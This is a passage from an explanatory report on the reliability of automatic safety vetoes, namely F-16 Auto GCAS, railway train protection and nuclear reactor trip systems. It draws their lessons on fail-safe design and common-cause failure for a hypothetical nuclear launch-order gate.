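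Auto GCAS monitors the subsystems it depends on and will not begin a recovery if one of them has failed. The London Underground's mechanical arm, by contrast, stops trains when its power fails. But a fighter in flight has no safe state as simple as a stopped train, and a recovery based on false navigation data could itself cause a crash. The pilot is nearly always awake and able to fly, so it is usually better for the system to do nothing after a fault.

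The weakness of this design is that the system may fail just when the pilot needs it. In December 2023 an F-16 flying from Kunsan in South Korea lost its combined GPS and inertial navigation in thick cloud. Torch's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash* reports that the pilot then relied on a standby instrument that contradicted the others, and became disoriented. He ejected safely, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (2024). Three years earlier, Captain Durwood Jones died when his F-16 crashed in Michigan at night. The aircraft had lost satellite data shortly after take-off, according to Air Combat Command's *ACC releases Accident Investigation Board Report for F-16 Crash in the Hiawatha*.

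Auto GCAS needs the same navigation data as the pilot, so one fault could both disorient the pilot and disable the protection. This would be a common-cause failure, though neither crash is a confirmed case of Auto GCAS shutting itself down.

A nuclear gate with the same rule would let orders through whenever it detected a fault in itself. An enemy could not prevent retaliation by damaging the gate, but an insider could disable it before sending an invalid order. If a faulty gate blocked orders instead, disabling it would not help the insider, but an enemy could damage it to prevent retaliation.

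### The record so far

On December 2, 2026, Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, said that Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported the figures and a plan to install the system on Israel's F-16s. US Air Force figures from 2022, quoted by The Aviationist, already listed 12 F-16s saved, plus three F-22s.

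The F-16 total is therefore probably out of date. The system made about 1.6 rescues a year up to 2022, and at that rate the chance of none in the next four years is well under 1%. Even the old total exceeds the Air Force's 2016 forecast that the system would save 10 lives over the F-16's remaining service life.

Deciding what counts as a rescue takes some judgement, because the pilot may also have contributed to the recovery. The first pilot on the list was also pulling back on the stick and reached 7 g, more than the system would have used. The student over Arizona regained consciousness during the recovery and added to the pull.

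Two other figures often appear alongside the rescues. In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. If those tests were representative, the true failure rate per recovery is very likely below 0.2%. The other figure is the designers' goal that the system be able to prevent 98% of past accidents. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* now states that goal as a capability, but the figure is not based on a count of crashes in service.

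Neither figure gives the rate of false activations, which pilots cared about most. Auto GCAS records data on every activation, so the Air Force should be able to calculate that rate, but its public tallies cover only rescues and outsiders cannot check it.

Accidents the system missed are also hard to count. In April 2018 an F-16 pilot in the Thunderbirds display team lost consciousness in a half-loop, much as the student had during a turn. He was incapacitated for about five seconds, began to move the controls roughly one second before impact, and died. The executive summary of the U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* attributes the crash to his loss of consciousness and does not mention Auto GCAS. The crash would count as a miss only if the aircraft had the system and it was active.

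### Will pilots fly more boldly?

Lyons and colleagues also worry about too much trust. A pilot who believes Auto GCAS will always intervene may fly more aggressively and treat the system as a combat tool. The chevrons could encourage this, because they show how much closer to the ground the aircraft can go. The design relies on pilots flying as they did before they had the system. The one-way argument for a nuclear gate likewise relies on leaders, planners and crews acting as they would without the gate.

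The researchers raise this as a possibility but do not report that it has happened. A rough calculation suggests that pilots' behaviour would have to change a lot to cancel the benefit. If the system prevents 98% of crashes into the ground, pilots would have to get into 50 times as many potentially fatal dives for deaths to return to their previous level. If it prevents 75%, they would have to get into four times as many.

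But bolder flying would also increase dangers that Auto GCAS does not address, such as collisions with other aircraft, which the Air Force Research Laboratory says account for 24% of the F-16's operational losses. Similarly, staff who relied on a gate to catch invalid orders might take less care over matters it could not check, such as whether the warning that prompted an authentic order was real.

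## How does automatic train protection enforce a stop, and how has it failed?

Automatic train protection is closer to a pure veto than Auto GCAS is. It can slow or stop a train that is going too fast or too far, but it cannot start one or choose its route. A stopped train is usually safe, so designers can make most faults stop the train. Trains have still collided because staff had switched the equipment off or because it failed to detect a train. In another case, a train ran far above a speed limit, without an accident, because the equipment had lost the speed limit data it was supposed to enforce.

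### The braking curve

A driver needs a *movement authority*, which is permission to travel along a specified section of track. On older lines, trackside signals give that permission. In newer systems, a control centre sends it by radio, together with the speed limits. A computer on the train then calculates how fast the train can go at each point and still stop before the end of that section.

A train moving at speed v, with brakes that slow it at a rate a, needs v²/2a to stop. It also covers a distance vt during the time t that the driver or the brakes take to react. The total is

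d = vt + v²/(2a).

A train travelling at 40 metres per second (144 km/h), with brakes that slow it at 0.8 metres per second squared, needs 1,000 metres to stop once the brakes take hold. If that takes 3 seconds, the train travels another 120 metres first, so the computer must apply the brakes at least 1,120 metres before the end of the train's movement authority. To give the driver 5 seconds' warning, it must sound an alarm 200 metres earlier, 1,320 metres before the end. If the driver brakes fully within those 5 seconds, the computer does not intervene.

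Repeating the calculation for every speed gives the *braking curve*. At half the speed, the braking distance falls to a quarter, or 250 metres. As in the example of the vehicle and the wall, the curve marks the edge of the safe set and depends on the brakes working as well as the model assumes. A 1% downhill slope lengthens the braking distance from 1,000 metres to about 1,140, which the computer can allow for from stored gradients. Slippery rails are harder to predict. In October 2024 a train slid past its stopping place at Talerddig in Wales and hit an oncoming train, killing one passenger.

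### From warning to enforcement

The simplest systems only warn. Britain's Automatic Warning System (AWS) uses magnets in the track ahead of a signal. A bell rings in the cab if the signal is clear, and a horn sounds if it shows caution or stop. After the horn, the brakes come on unless the driver presses a button within a few seconds. Once the driver presses it, AWS does nothing more, even if the train passes a red signal. Drivers press the button so often that it can become a reflex, much as F-16 pilots learned to ignore their early warnings.

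Britain later added the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which brakes a train that passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. It checks speed only at fixed points. The European Train Control System (ETCS) supervises the train continuously against a braking curve. At level 2, trains receive permission to proceed by radio and the line needs no trackside signals.

US railroads use positive train control (PTC), which generally works on top of the existing signals and rules. By law it must be designed to prevent collisions between trains, derailments from excess speed, entry into work zones, and movement through a switch left in the wrong position. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates US rail safety, says PTC covers nearly 59,000 route-miles. *Rail Safety and Opportunities for Progress* (Rush and Moscoso, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure and equates it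 to just over 40% of the US network.

| System | When it brakes | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | The driver does not acknowledge a horn | A driver can acknowledge it and still pass a red signal |
| TPWS | The train passes a red signal or approaches one too fast | It checks speed only at fixed points |
| ETCS level 2 | The train exceeds its permitted speed or nears the end of its authority too fast | It enforces whatever data the control centre sends |
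| US PTC | As ETCS, plus work zones and misplaced switches | It may not detect standing vehicles when trains run at low speed under "restricted" rules |

### Southall: protection that was not switched on

On 19 September 1997 a high-speed train from Swansea to London passed a red signal at Southall and hit a freight train crossing its path. Seven people died. The driver had not responded to two caution signals, and by the time he saw the red one he no longer had room to stop.

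The leading cab had AWS and a full protection system that could have braked the train without the driver. Staff had isolated the AWS after a fault, and nobody had switched on the full system, which was still on trial on that route. The operator kept the train in passenger service at up to 125 mph with neither system working, and a court later fined it £1.5 million.

The accident exposed a weakness of fail-safe equipment. When train protection equipment fails safe, it tends to hold the brakes on, so staff may have to isolate it before the train can move. The train can then run without protection unless a rule keeps it out of service or restricts it to low speed.

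The collision at Southall happened after a train ran past a red signal, which railways call a *signal passed at danger*. So did the collision at Ladbroke Grove two years later, which killed 31 people. The train that passed the signal at Ladbroke Grove had the Automatic Warning System (AWS), but nothing that would brake for a red signal once the driver had acknowledged the horn. Britain finished fitting the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) at the end of 2003, and no signal passed at danger has since led to a collision on that scale.

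Drivers in Britain still pass red signals a few hundred times a year. TPWS often stops the train before it reaches anything it could hit, though it does not prevent most of these errors. It probably doesn't account for all of the improvement in safety, since railways also improved driver training and signal placement over the same years.

### Right-side and wrong-side failures

Most protection systems also need information about which parts of the line are occupied. Many railways use *track circuits*, which divide the line into electrically separate sections. A transmitter at one end of a section sends a signal through the rails to a receiver at the other. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal, so the receiver no longer picks it up and the circuit shows the section as occupied.

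A broken wire or a dead power supply also cuts off the signal, so the system treats the section as occupied and stops traffic. Railway engineers call this a *right-side failure*, a fault that makes the system more restrictive than it should be. A *wrong-side failure* makes it less restrictive, for example by reporting an occupied section as clear. In protection engineering terms, right-side failures cause spurious trips and wrong-side failures cause failures on demand.

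Fail-safe design makes the faults that engineers foresee tend to fail safely, but it cannot cover every fault. Rust or dirt can keep a train's wheels from connecting the rails electrically, which engineers call loss of shunt. In December 2025 the FRA warned that this could keep the warnings at level crossings from activating (*FRA issues safety alerts to warn railroads about grade crossing incidents*, 2025). A stray signal can also hide a train, because a track circuit registers the line as empty when it receives a signal close enough to the right one.

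### Fort Totten: a train the circuit did not detect

A stray signal of this kind hid a train on the Washington Metro on 22 June 2009. The train had stopped near Fort Totten station, and another train hit it from behind. Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train, and ambulances took 52 to hospital, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010).

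The electronics of one track circuit had begun to oscillate and produce a signal that looked valid. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Finds Design Anomaly Leading to Signal Failure in DC Metro Crash* explains that this signal reached the receiver by an unintended path that bypassed the rails, so a train's wheels could not interrupt it. The circuit reported the section as vacant while a train was in it.

The control system sent speed commands only to trains it had detected. The undetected train lost its commands and stopped inside the faulty section, while the train behind kept receiving commands to proceed. Halting a train that has no valid command is a fail-safe response, but here it left the train where the rest of the system could not protect it.

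Five days before the crash, workers had replaced a component that connects the circuit to the rails. The new one came from a different manufacturer and required a change in the transmitter's power. According to the board's findings, reproduced in *NTSB hearing on Ft Totten*, the power change was within the equipment's design limits and would not have hidden a train if there had been no oscillation.

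The Metro had an earlier warning in 2005, when trains nearly collided twice near Rosslyn station after a track circuit failed to detect a stopped train. Engineers then developed a better test, but the Metro never adopted it across the system. The board judged that this test would have identified the faulty circuit at Fort Totten. Staff had also come to see track-circuit alarms as minor problems that needed no action, according to IEEE Spectrum's *US Safety Board Determines DC Metro Crash Was Failure*. That habit is easier to understand on a railway where equipment normally fails safe.

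A nuclear gate that opens when it receives a valid code would share the track circuit's weakness. The imitation signal at Fort Totten was accidental, but an adversary or insider could try to imitate the code deliberately.

### Cambrian: a restart that lost the speed limits

The failure on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales injured nobody, but it may be more relevant to a software-based gate. The line had used a pilot installation of ETCS level 2 since 2011. On 20 October 2017 a train travelled at about 80 km/h through a section with a temporary limit of 30 km/h, because the signalling system was no longer sending the limit to trains. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), traces the events to the previous evening.

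Just after 23:00, a train requested part of a movement authority that it had already given up and another train now held. The computer that issues authorities restarted itself, as its designers intended when authorities conflict. Such restarts happened 10 to 12 times a year. Three trains waited without authorities until staff resumed normal working at about 23:19.

During the restart, a second computer should have reloaded the temporary speed restrictions into the first. It did not reload those for the coast line, but the signallers' screen showed them as loaded. The drivers of the first three trains to cross the affected stretch the next morning reported nothing. The fourth driver reported a fault with his display after running through the restriction between Barmouth and Llanaber at about 10:02.

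All seven temporary speed restrictions on the line were meant to give people at level crossings enough time to see a train coming. A train first visible 100 metres from a crossing would arrive in 12 seconds at 30 km/h, but in only 4.5 seconds at 80 km/h. The line had no trackside signs for temporary limits because the screen in the cab was supposed to show them. Drivers were also supposed to know the limits from a weekly notice, but this was evidently not a reliable backup.

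The designer, Ansaldo STS, had recognised that the reload needed an independent check and expected signallers to provide it by looking at their screen. But a single fault could affect both the reload and the screen, so the check was not independent. In this common-cause failure, the signallers could only confirm what the faulty system showed them. The infrastructure owner, Network Rail, and an independent safety assessor had both reviewed the design documents, but neither noticed that the documents did not properly define how the screen would get correct data.

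The restart was also dangerous because losing a speed restriction left the train free to run at the normal line speed. Losing a movement authority was safe, because a train without one has to stop. Fail-safe design works best when the system prohibits an action until it receives permission. A nuclear gate that stored a list of forbidden orders could lose the list in a restart and let every order through. If it required positive permission for each order, the same restart would make it block valid orders instead.

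Stewart (2024), in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, a letter from Britain's rail regulator, reports that an upgraded system, in use since May 2022, keeps the restrictions in memory that survives a restart. Tests showed that the 2017 failure no longer occurs, but they formed only a small part of the safety case because conventional testing cannot fully guarantee how software will behave. The case rests mainly on compliance with software development standards.

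Stewart's letter also describes the older arrangement on High Speed 1, the line from London to the Channel Tunnel. Staff there can set a speed restriction with a physical switch and padlock it in place. The setting survives a loss of power. If the signalling computer for an area restarts, it automatically applies all the remotely controlled protections in that area, so the line returns in its more restrictive condition.

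### How reliable is positive train control?

Needless stops are far more common than failures like these, and US railroads have recorded enough of them to estimate a rate. In *Positive Train Control (PTC) Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability (RAM) Study*, Vieira, Brosseau and colleagues (2026) used trouble reports from four railroads, covering 2018 to 2020, in a model of train operations. They estimated that PTC causes 182.7 unnecessary stops per million train-miles. That is about one every 5,500 miles, or every 220 hours of running at the study's average speed of 24.6 mph.

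The four railroads' rates ranged from 126 to 464. An older target allowed no more than one false enforcement per million train-miles, but the rates are not directly comparable with it because the newer measure also counts cases in which a train has to stop for reasons such as trackside equipment not communicating.

PTC was active 99.79% of the time, up from 95.23% in an earlier phase of the research, so trains ran unprotected for about one hour in 480. Onboard software caused the most needless stops, while onboard hardware caused the most unprotected time because crews usually cannot repair it on the way and have to cut out PTC and continue. In the model, making that hardware five times as reliable would cut unprotected time by about 60% but needless stops by only 15%.

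The trouble reports were often vague, and at one railroad more than 30% of the events in early 2020 had no identifiable cause. The data are also several years old and show most of the railroads improving, so the exact rates may be out of date. However, needless stops are unlikely to have become rare.

All PTC-related delays together, including those from crew errors, reduced average train speed by only 0.2%, so railroads can afford many spurious trips.

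More recent national figures cover *initialization failures*, in which PTC does not activate on a train before it enters protected track. FRA (2024) counted about 236 on passenger trains and 894 on freight trains in 2023, or roughly three a day in all. Railroads also voluntarily reported eight outages that year that each stopped PTC from activating on several trains.

Each quarter, railroads must also report how often crews disable PTC and how often it malfunctions, with the source of the fault. They also report enforcements (automatic interventions) in which PTC can reasonably be assumed to have prevented an accident. The number of these enforcements would come closest to a count of successes. The Federal Register's *Quarterly Reports of Positive Train Control System Performance* (2024) lists these categories but gives no national totals, so it does not show how many needless stops the railroads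 accept for each accident avoided.

### Running trains without protection

If PTC fails during a journey, US rules let the train continue at reduced speed. According to eCFR's *PTC system use and failures*, the official online text of the regulation, the limits depend on which other protection remains:

- 79 mph where signals in the cab work together with automatic train control;
- 59 mph for passenger trains and 49 mph for most freight trains where ordinary block signals are in place;
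- 40 mph where there are no block signals.

Freight trains carrying certain toxic materials have lower limits. The crew must report the failure, and a train with faulty onboard equipment may go no farther than the next designated repair location.

The speed limits partly make up for the lost protection by shortening the braking distance. A train at 59 mph needs about 56% of the distance it would need at 79 mph. The operator at Southall had not reduced its train's speed in this way. Speed limits have no exact equivalent for a nuclear order, which cannot be half carried out. But a government could require extra human checks, and accept the delay, whenever its gate was out of service.

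The rule is stricter before departure. If PTC fails to initialize, the train generally may not leave. Until the end of 2022, a temporary exception let such trains run at reduced speed. After the exception lapsed, one failed server could strand passengers and halt freight across a whole railroad.

In October 2024 the FRA proposed a narrower replacement. If a system-wide fault stopped PTC from initializing on several trains, they could run for 24 hours under the speed limits that apply when PTC fails during a journey. After that they would have to run at *restricted speed*, slow enough to stop within half the distance the crew can see and never above 20 mph. The proposal would not cover a single train with faulty onboard equipment.

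The proposal also allowed empty passenger trains to travel to a repair site without PTC, at no more than 49 mph and with no other traffic in the section ahead. Railroads that wanted to switch PTC off for maintenance or upgrades would still need the FRA's approval, and would have to show that the outage was as short and limited as possible.

Railroads strongly supported these aims. Unions accepted the need to keep trains moving, but feared that the flexibility would reduce safety or delay repairs. The tighter limit after 24 hours was partly a response to these concerns, because it makes a long outage more disruptive for the railroad. Two commuter railroads told the FRA that recent outages had lasted only about two hours, which suggests that many outages would end before the tighter limit applied.

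The FRA extended the public comment period in December 2024, but by July 8, 2026 it had not added the proposal to the regulation, which still contained the exceptions that had expired in 2022. FRA's *Repealing a Redundant Reporting Requirement* (2025) describes an amendment that removed only a duplicate reporting duty. The proposal seems to be neither adopted nor withdrawn, and railroads still have to ask permission case by case. Two Florida railroads, Brightline and Florida East Coast, did so in December 2025 for a temporary outage, as FRA's *Brightline Trains Florida's and Florida East Coast Railway's Requests To Operate* records.

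### When crews rely on the limit

Train protection can also change how people drive while it is working. Researchers raised this worry about Auto GCAS without evidence that it had happened, but there is now some evidence from railways. FRA's *Safety Advisory 2026-01; Restricted Speed* (2026) lists seven collisions between February 2024 and May 2026 in which crews appear to have broken the rules on restricted speed or the related signals. FRA's preliminary investigations found that such collisions often involve excessive reliance on PTC, along with distraction and failure to slow down in poor visibility.

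In many configurations, PTC enforces only the 20 mph upper limit of restricted speed. The crew still has to judge how far ahead the track is visible and how quickly the train can stop. On a curve or in fog, a safe speed may be far below 20 mph. The FRA found that some crews treated the enforced limit as the whole rule.

This weakens the second assumption of the one-way argument, that people behave as they would without the gate. The evidence is limited, because the FRA does not say how many of the seven crews relied on PTC or how many similar collisions would have happened without it. But five of the seven trains were moving at 20 mph or less when they collided, so strictly enforcing the upper limit would not have prevented those collisions.

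## How does a reactor trip system work, and how reliable has it proved?

The railroad figures show how often train protection stops trains needlessly, but little about how often it fails to stop a train in danger. For US nuclear power stations, the best public evidence is about this second kind of error. In the 1990s, engineers working for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, estimated how often a reactor's trip system would fail when needed and which parts would cause the failure.

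A reactor trip, or *scram*, drops control rods into the core, where they absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction within seconds. In a pressurized water reactor, the most common type, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators, which make steam for a turbine. The example below, from *Reliability Study* (Eide, Beck and colleagues, 1998), is a Westinghouse reactor of this type with four coolant loops.

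### From a pressure sensor to falling rods

Suppose the pressure of the cooling water climbs too high.

1. Four sensors measure the pressure separately, and each feeds its own *channel* of electronics.
2. In each channel, a switch called a bistable changes state when the reading passes the *set point*, the limit that engineers have fixed in advance.
3. Every bistable reports to two separate sets of logic, called *trains*. A train orders a trip if at least two of the four channels agree. With this 2-out-of-4 voting, one faulty channel can neither cause a trip nor prevent one.
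4. A driver card in each train then opens that train's *trip breaker*, a large switch in the power supply to the control rods.
5. The two breakers sit one after the other on the same supply, so opening either cuts the power. The drives lose their grip and 40 to 60 rod assemblies fall into the core.

The system monitors many other conditions in a similar way, including the neutron level, coolant flow and the water level in the steam generators. Almost any upset that calls for a trip should set off at least three different signals.

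Each breaker has two coils that can open it. The undervoltage coil needs a constant voltage to keep the breaker closed, and if the voltage is lost, a spring opens the breaker. This is fail-safe in the same way as the spring-loaded arm on the London Underground. The shunt coil needs power to open the breaker, so it is not fail-safe, but it is the stronger of the two.

A separate control system moves the rods in and out during normal operation. Engineers keep it apart from the trip system because the control system may itself cause the emergency, for example by pulling rods out when it shouldn't. If both systems relied on one sensor and it read too low, the controller might raise the power while the trip system failed to detect the rise. The breakers also cut the electricity supply to the rod controller, so no command from it can hold the rods up.

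Operators can trip the reactor by hand from the control room. They may notice a developing problem before any reading reaches its set point, and the signal from their switch goes to the breakers without passing through the trains' driver cards.

Staff test each train and its breaker every two months while the reactor runs. During the test, which Eide and colleagues assume takes about two hours, a spare breaker carries the current and only the other train can trip the reactor automatically.

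### Salem: two breakers with the same fault

In the 1960s, US engineers thought this redundancy made a failure to trip so unlikely, at less than one in a million per year, that plants did not have to be designed to survive one. The Atomic Energy Commission's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards questioned that belief in 1969. In 1983, both breakers failed together at the Salem plant in New Jersey.

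On 22 February 1983, operators had brought Salem's first reactor to 20% power during startup when the water in a steam generator fell too low. The trip system sent a valid signal, but neither breaker opened. About three seconds later the operators, who had seen the water level dropping, tripped the reactor by hand. According to the NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, an analysis of the events, investigators focused on why the operators had tripped the reactor and did not notice that the breakers had failed.

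The plant restarted, and on 25 February, at 12% power, the same signal arrived and both breakers again stayed closed until the operators intervened 25 seconds later. Reviewers discovered only then that the automatic trip had failed on both days. The control room indications and computer data had shown the first failure, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* points out. The NRC fined the owners $850,000, its largest fine up to then.

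The latch in each breaker's undervoltage device had jammed, which the NRC's *Issue 75* attributes to excessive wear from improper maintenance. The device was fail-safe against a loss of voltage but not against a stuck latch. Both breakers contained the same device and had received the same poor maintenance, so the second added little protection. The manual trip worked because it also powered the shunt coils, which the automatic system did not use at the time.

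NRC analysts later put the chance of core damage at 0.23% for each event. They assumed a 10% chance that the operators would not have tripped the reactor. Their model did not account for the low power, which may have made the real danger smaller.

The NRC had warned plants about closely related breaker problems in 1977, 1979 and 1981. Another warning came on 6 January 1983, when Salem's second reactor tripped in circumstances that the NRC's *LER No. 311/83-001 and 311/82-072* models as the failure of one train. After the February failures, problems were also found in two other types of breaker, at the McGuire and San Onofre plants, according to the NRC.

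The NRC then required Westinghouse plants to have the automatic signal power the shunt coil as well. Every plant had to analyse unscheduled shutdowns before restarting, test the trip system after maintenance, and test each of its trip mechanisms independently. If staff tested both coils of a breaker together, a working shunt coil could hide a jammed latch, much as the operators' quick reaction hid the first failure at Salem.

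### Estimating a failure that has not happened

Eide and colleagues studied Westinghouse plants from 1984 to 1995, deliberately starting after Salem. The plants had 1,845 unplanned trips in those years, and the trip system never failed as a whole.

A clean record of that length proves less than it might seem to. A common statistical method counts "no failures" as half a failure, which gives

0.5 / 1,846 ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁴,

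or about one failure in 3,700 demands. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in a million to one in a thousand. To support an estimate ten times lower in this way, the plants would have needed over 18,000 trips without a failure, or about 120 years at the rate of that period.

The researchers therefore looked at components, which do fail. They and their colleagues reviewed about 15,000 reports of equipment problems, judging whether each component had lost its ability to help trip the reactor and whether it had failed completely. Between 800 and 900 reports described, or may have described, such a failure. They compared the failures with the number of trips and tests to get a failure rate for each kind of component.

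They then combined these rates in a *fault tree*, a diagram of every combination of component failures that would make the whole system fail. They counted the system as failed if at least 10 of 50 rods did not drop fully into the core.

The mean estimate was 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, or about one failure in 45,000 demands, assuming that nobody pressed the manual switch. The 5–95% range was 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.7 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in 170,000 to one in 18,000. These figures are for equipment of that period, after the repairs that followed Salem.

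They also depend on the model. The plant owners' own earlier estimates ranged from 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. Eide and colleagues think this 150-fold spread came more from different assumptions and generic data than from real differences between plants. In most of those estimates, the breakers were also the largest contributor, whereas they contributed less than 10% in the new study.

The study excluded spurious trips, in which a breaker opened for no reason. The researchers classed these as "fail-safe" because they did not stop the system from shutting the reactor down. That makes sense for their purpose, but it means the estimate of 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ applies to negative control, not positive control.

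### Why a second copy helps less than it should

About 95% of the estimated failure probability came from common-cause failures. Without them, the system would have failed on about one demand in a million.

The largest contribution, 46%, came from the two driver cards, one in each train. A single card had an estimated 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ chance of failing on demand. If the cards failed independently, the chance of losing both would be

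(3.4 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁷,

or about one in nine million. Eide and colleagues estimated the chance of both failing from a shared cause at 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, nearly 90 times higher. Put another way, about 3% of a card's failures would also affect the other card. That small overlap accounts for nearly all of the danger from losing the pair. A third identical card would make three independent failures extremely unlikely, but the same shared cause might well disable it too.

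Redundancy did work when only one card failed. In both 1985 and 1991, a driver card failed during an unplanned trip, and the other train shut the reactor down.

In 1989, maintenance work at a plant that was already shut down disabled both cards. Staff found the damage before the reactor returned to power, so the researchers left this event out of their main estimate. Including it would have raised the estimate by 62%, to about 3.6 × 10⁻⁵. That reason is open to question, because in 1991 another plant restarted with one card disabled by maintenance, and staff discovered the fault only after a later trip.

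However, Westinghouse had redesigned the card to resist this kind of damage, and the study found no card failures between mid-1991 and the end of 1995. There was little direct evidence on double card failures, so the estimate relied heavily on how often other parts had failed together. This makes the 46% less certain than its precision suggests.

The NRC's *Babcock & Wilcox RPS Executive Summary* attributes 80% of common-cause events in reactor trip systems, across all US reactor makers, to ordinary wear or to equipment drifting out of specification. Design and manufacturing faults account for 7% and human errors for 6%. Worn or drifting parts usually still work, so regular testing can catch many of them before they fail completely.

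### What a different path adds

Allowing for a manual trip lowered the estimate for the Westinghouse system from 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.5 × 10⁻⁶. The benefit varied greatly between parts of the system:

| Part that fails | Failures per million demands, automatic trip only | With manual trip |
|---|---|---|
| Logic trains, including driver cards | 13 | 0.13 |
| Channels | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| Trip breakers | 1.6 | 1.6 |
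| Control rods | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Whole system | 22 | 5.5 |

(Rounding affects the totals.)

The manual switch bypasses the driver cards, so it removes almost all of the danger from the trains. It uses the same breakers and rods as the automatic trip, so it cannot help if the breakers jam or the rods stick.

The improvement for the channels depends on what the operators can see. Eide and colleagues assumed that operators would fail to act 1% of the time if the trip signals appeared in the control room, but 50% of the time if most of the signals were missing. The 1% may be optimistic, since the Salem analysis used 10%, but using 10% would raise the total only from 5.5 to about 6.7 per million. The 50% matters more, because a person who relies on the same instruments as the machine is a weak check on it. The signallers on the Cambrian line were in this position when their screen showed speed restrictions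 that the system had lost.

This manual path gives people a second way to stop the reactor, whereas an override would let them proceed after a trip. The nearest equivalent for a nuclear gate would be an officer who could hold back an order that the gate had passed. The officer would be of little use without information that did not come through the gate. The officer could also hold back a valid order by mistake, an error that the reactor figures again leave out.

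Babcock & Wilcox reactors have a second automatic path of a different design. The NRC's summary for 1984 to 1998 gives mean estimates of 7.8 × 10⁻⁷ for most of these plants and 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ for Davis-Besse, which has its own version. These are roughly 28 and 14 times lower than the Westinghouse figure. The comparison supports using diverse designs, although the researchers had only about 600 events to review and the systems differ in other ways.

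In most of the Babcock & Wilcox plants, the two paths drop different groups of rods, but at Davis-Besse both paths drop all of them, so the rods remain a significant shared weakness. A manual trip lowers the estimated probability of failure by only 48% at Davis-Besse, compared with about 99% in the more common design, where it falls to 8.7 × 10⁻⁹, or one failure in 115 million demands. No operating record could confirm a number that small, and a single shared cause missing from the model could make it badly wrong.

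In June 1984, the NRC issued 10 CFR 50.62, a rule on events in which a reactor should trip but does not. eCFR's *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events* gives the version in force in August 2026, which requires every pressurized water reactor to have equipment that starts the emergency water supply to the steam generators and shuts off the turbine. This equipment must be different from the trip system and independent of it, from the sensors' output to the final device that acts.

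This equipment limits the damage from a failed trip but does not drop the rods. Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering plants must also have a second, diverse scram system, but Westinghouse plants, including Salem, need not. Boiling water reactors must have another way to insert the rods, plus a system that can inject a neutron-absorbing boron solution. Before the rule, NRC staff had considered a second scram system as a general solution, but thought nobody had proposed a completely acceptable design.

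For nuclear weapons, a comparable second layer might be a lock in the weapon that stays locked even if an invalid order passes the gate. The lock would add protection only against faults, forged codes or insiders that could not defeat both layers at once.

### Why reactors trip less often

The danger from a failed trip also depends on how often a reactor needs one. The same NRC staff thought it impractical to reduce the frequency of upsets enough to solve the problem. But the rate of unplanned trips at Westinghouse plants fell by about 90% between 1984 and 1995.

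*Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Johnson and Ma, 2023) lists 46 events linked to unplanned trips across all US plants in 2020, 42 in 2021 and 41 in 2022. The number of trips may be slightly lower, because one trip can appear under more than one heading. With 92 reactors operating in 2022, there was fewer than one trip for every two reactors that year. The Westinghouse plants averaged 3.4 trips per reactor-year over the period of the earlier study.

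At a failure probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ per trip, 3.4 trips per reactor each year would mean one failed trip in about 13,000 reactor-years. At the 2022 trip rate, it would be one in about 100,000 reactor-years. Reducing how often reactors need to trip can therefore lower the danger as much as considerably improving the trip system.

Eide and colleagues report the fall without explaining it, but several changes probably contributed. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry began comparing plants' trip rates and working to reduce them. The reviews required after Salem probably also helped owners find and fix recurring causes.

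A change in testing probably prevented some spurious trips. Before 1986, staff tested each channel monthly and set it to "trip" during the test, so a false signal from another channel could supply the second of the two votes needed to shut the reactor down. Westinghouse then won approval to test each channel every three months and to bypass it during the test. This left fewer channels monitoring the reactor during a test, but Eide and colleagues found no significant loss of reliability.

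Not all of these trips were spurious. Of the 41 events in 2022, five involved a loss of feedwater, the water supply to the steam generators or reactor, and two a loss of the normal means of removing heat. The other 34 were "general transients", a category that mixes spurious trips with manual trips, turbine trips and partial losses of feedwater. Many of these were correct responses to real trouble. The falling total therefore mainly reflects fewer plant upsets and does not measure the rate of false alarms.

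The NRC also keeps a count of manual and automatic scrams since 2011. According to *Operating Reactor Scram Trending*, this count uses different criteria from some other NRC statistics, so the totals may not match.

### When every channel runs the same program

Much of the evidence so far comes from analog equipment, whose parts wear out at different times. Identical copies of a program don't wear out, but they share every mistake, and testing reveals a mistake only if it includes the input that triggers it.

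The Westinghouse study included an early digital system, Eagle-21, which replaced the signal processing in the channels. It had 11 serious failures, most of them lockups that stopped a channel from processing any trip signals. The cause was a timing problem in a computer chip, and staff replaced the chips with ones from a different manufacturer. Eagle-21 constantly checked itself and raised an alarm at each failure, so staff could make repairs within hours. None of the failures occurred during an unplanned trip. The estimate for the whole system with Eagle-21 was 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, almost the same as for the analog version, because the driver cards and other shared weaknesses remained.

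Under 10 CFR 50.59, US plants can make some changes without asking the NRC first. In 2018 the NRC supplemented its guidance on using this rule for digital upgrades. *Industry readying for digital upgrades of safety-related instrumentation and control systems*, by the industry's trade body, NEI, explains that owners can use "qualitative assessments" to show that failure, including common-cause failure due to software, is sufficiently unlikely. These assessments rely on engineering judgement rather than a calculated failure rate.

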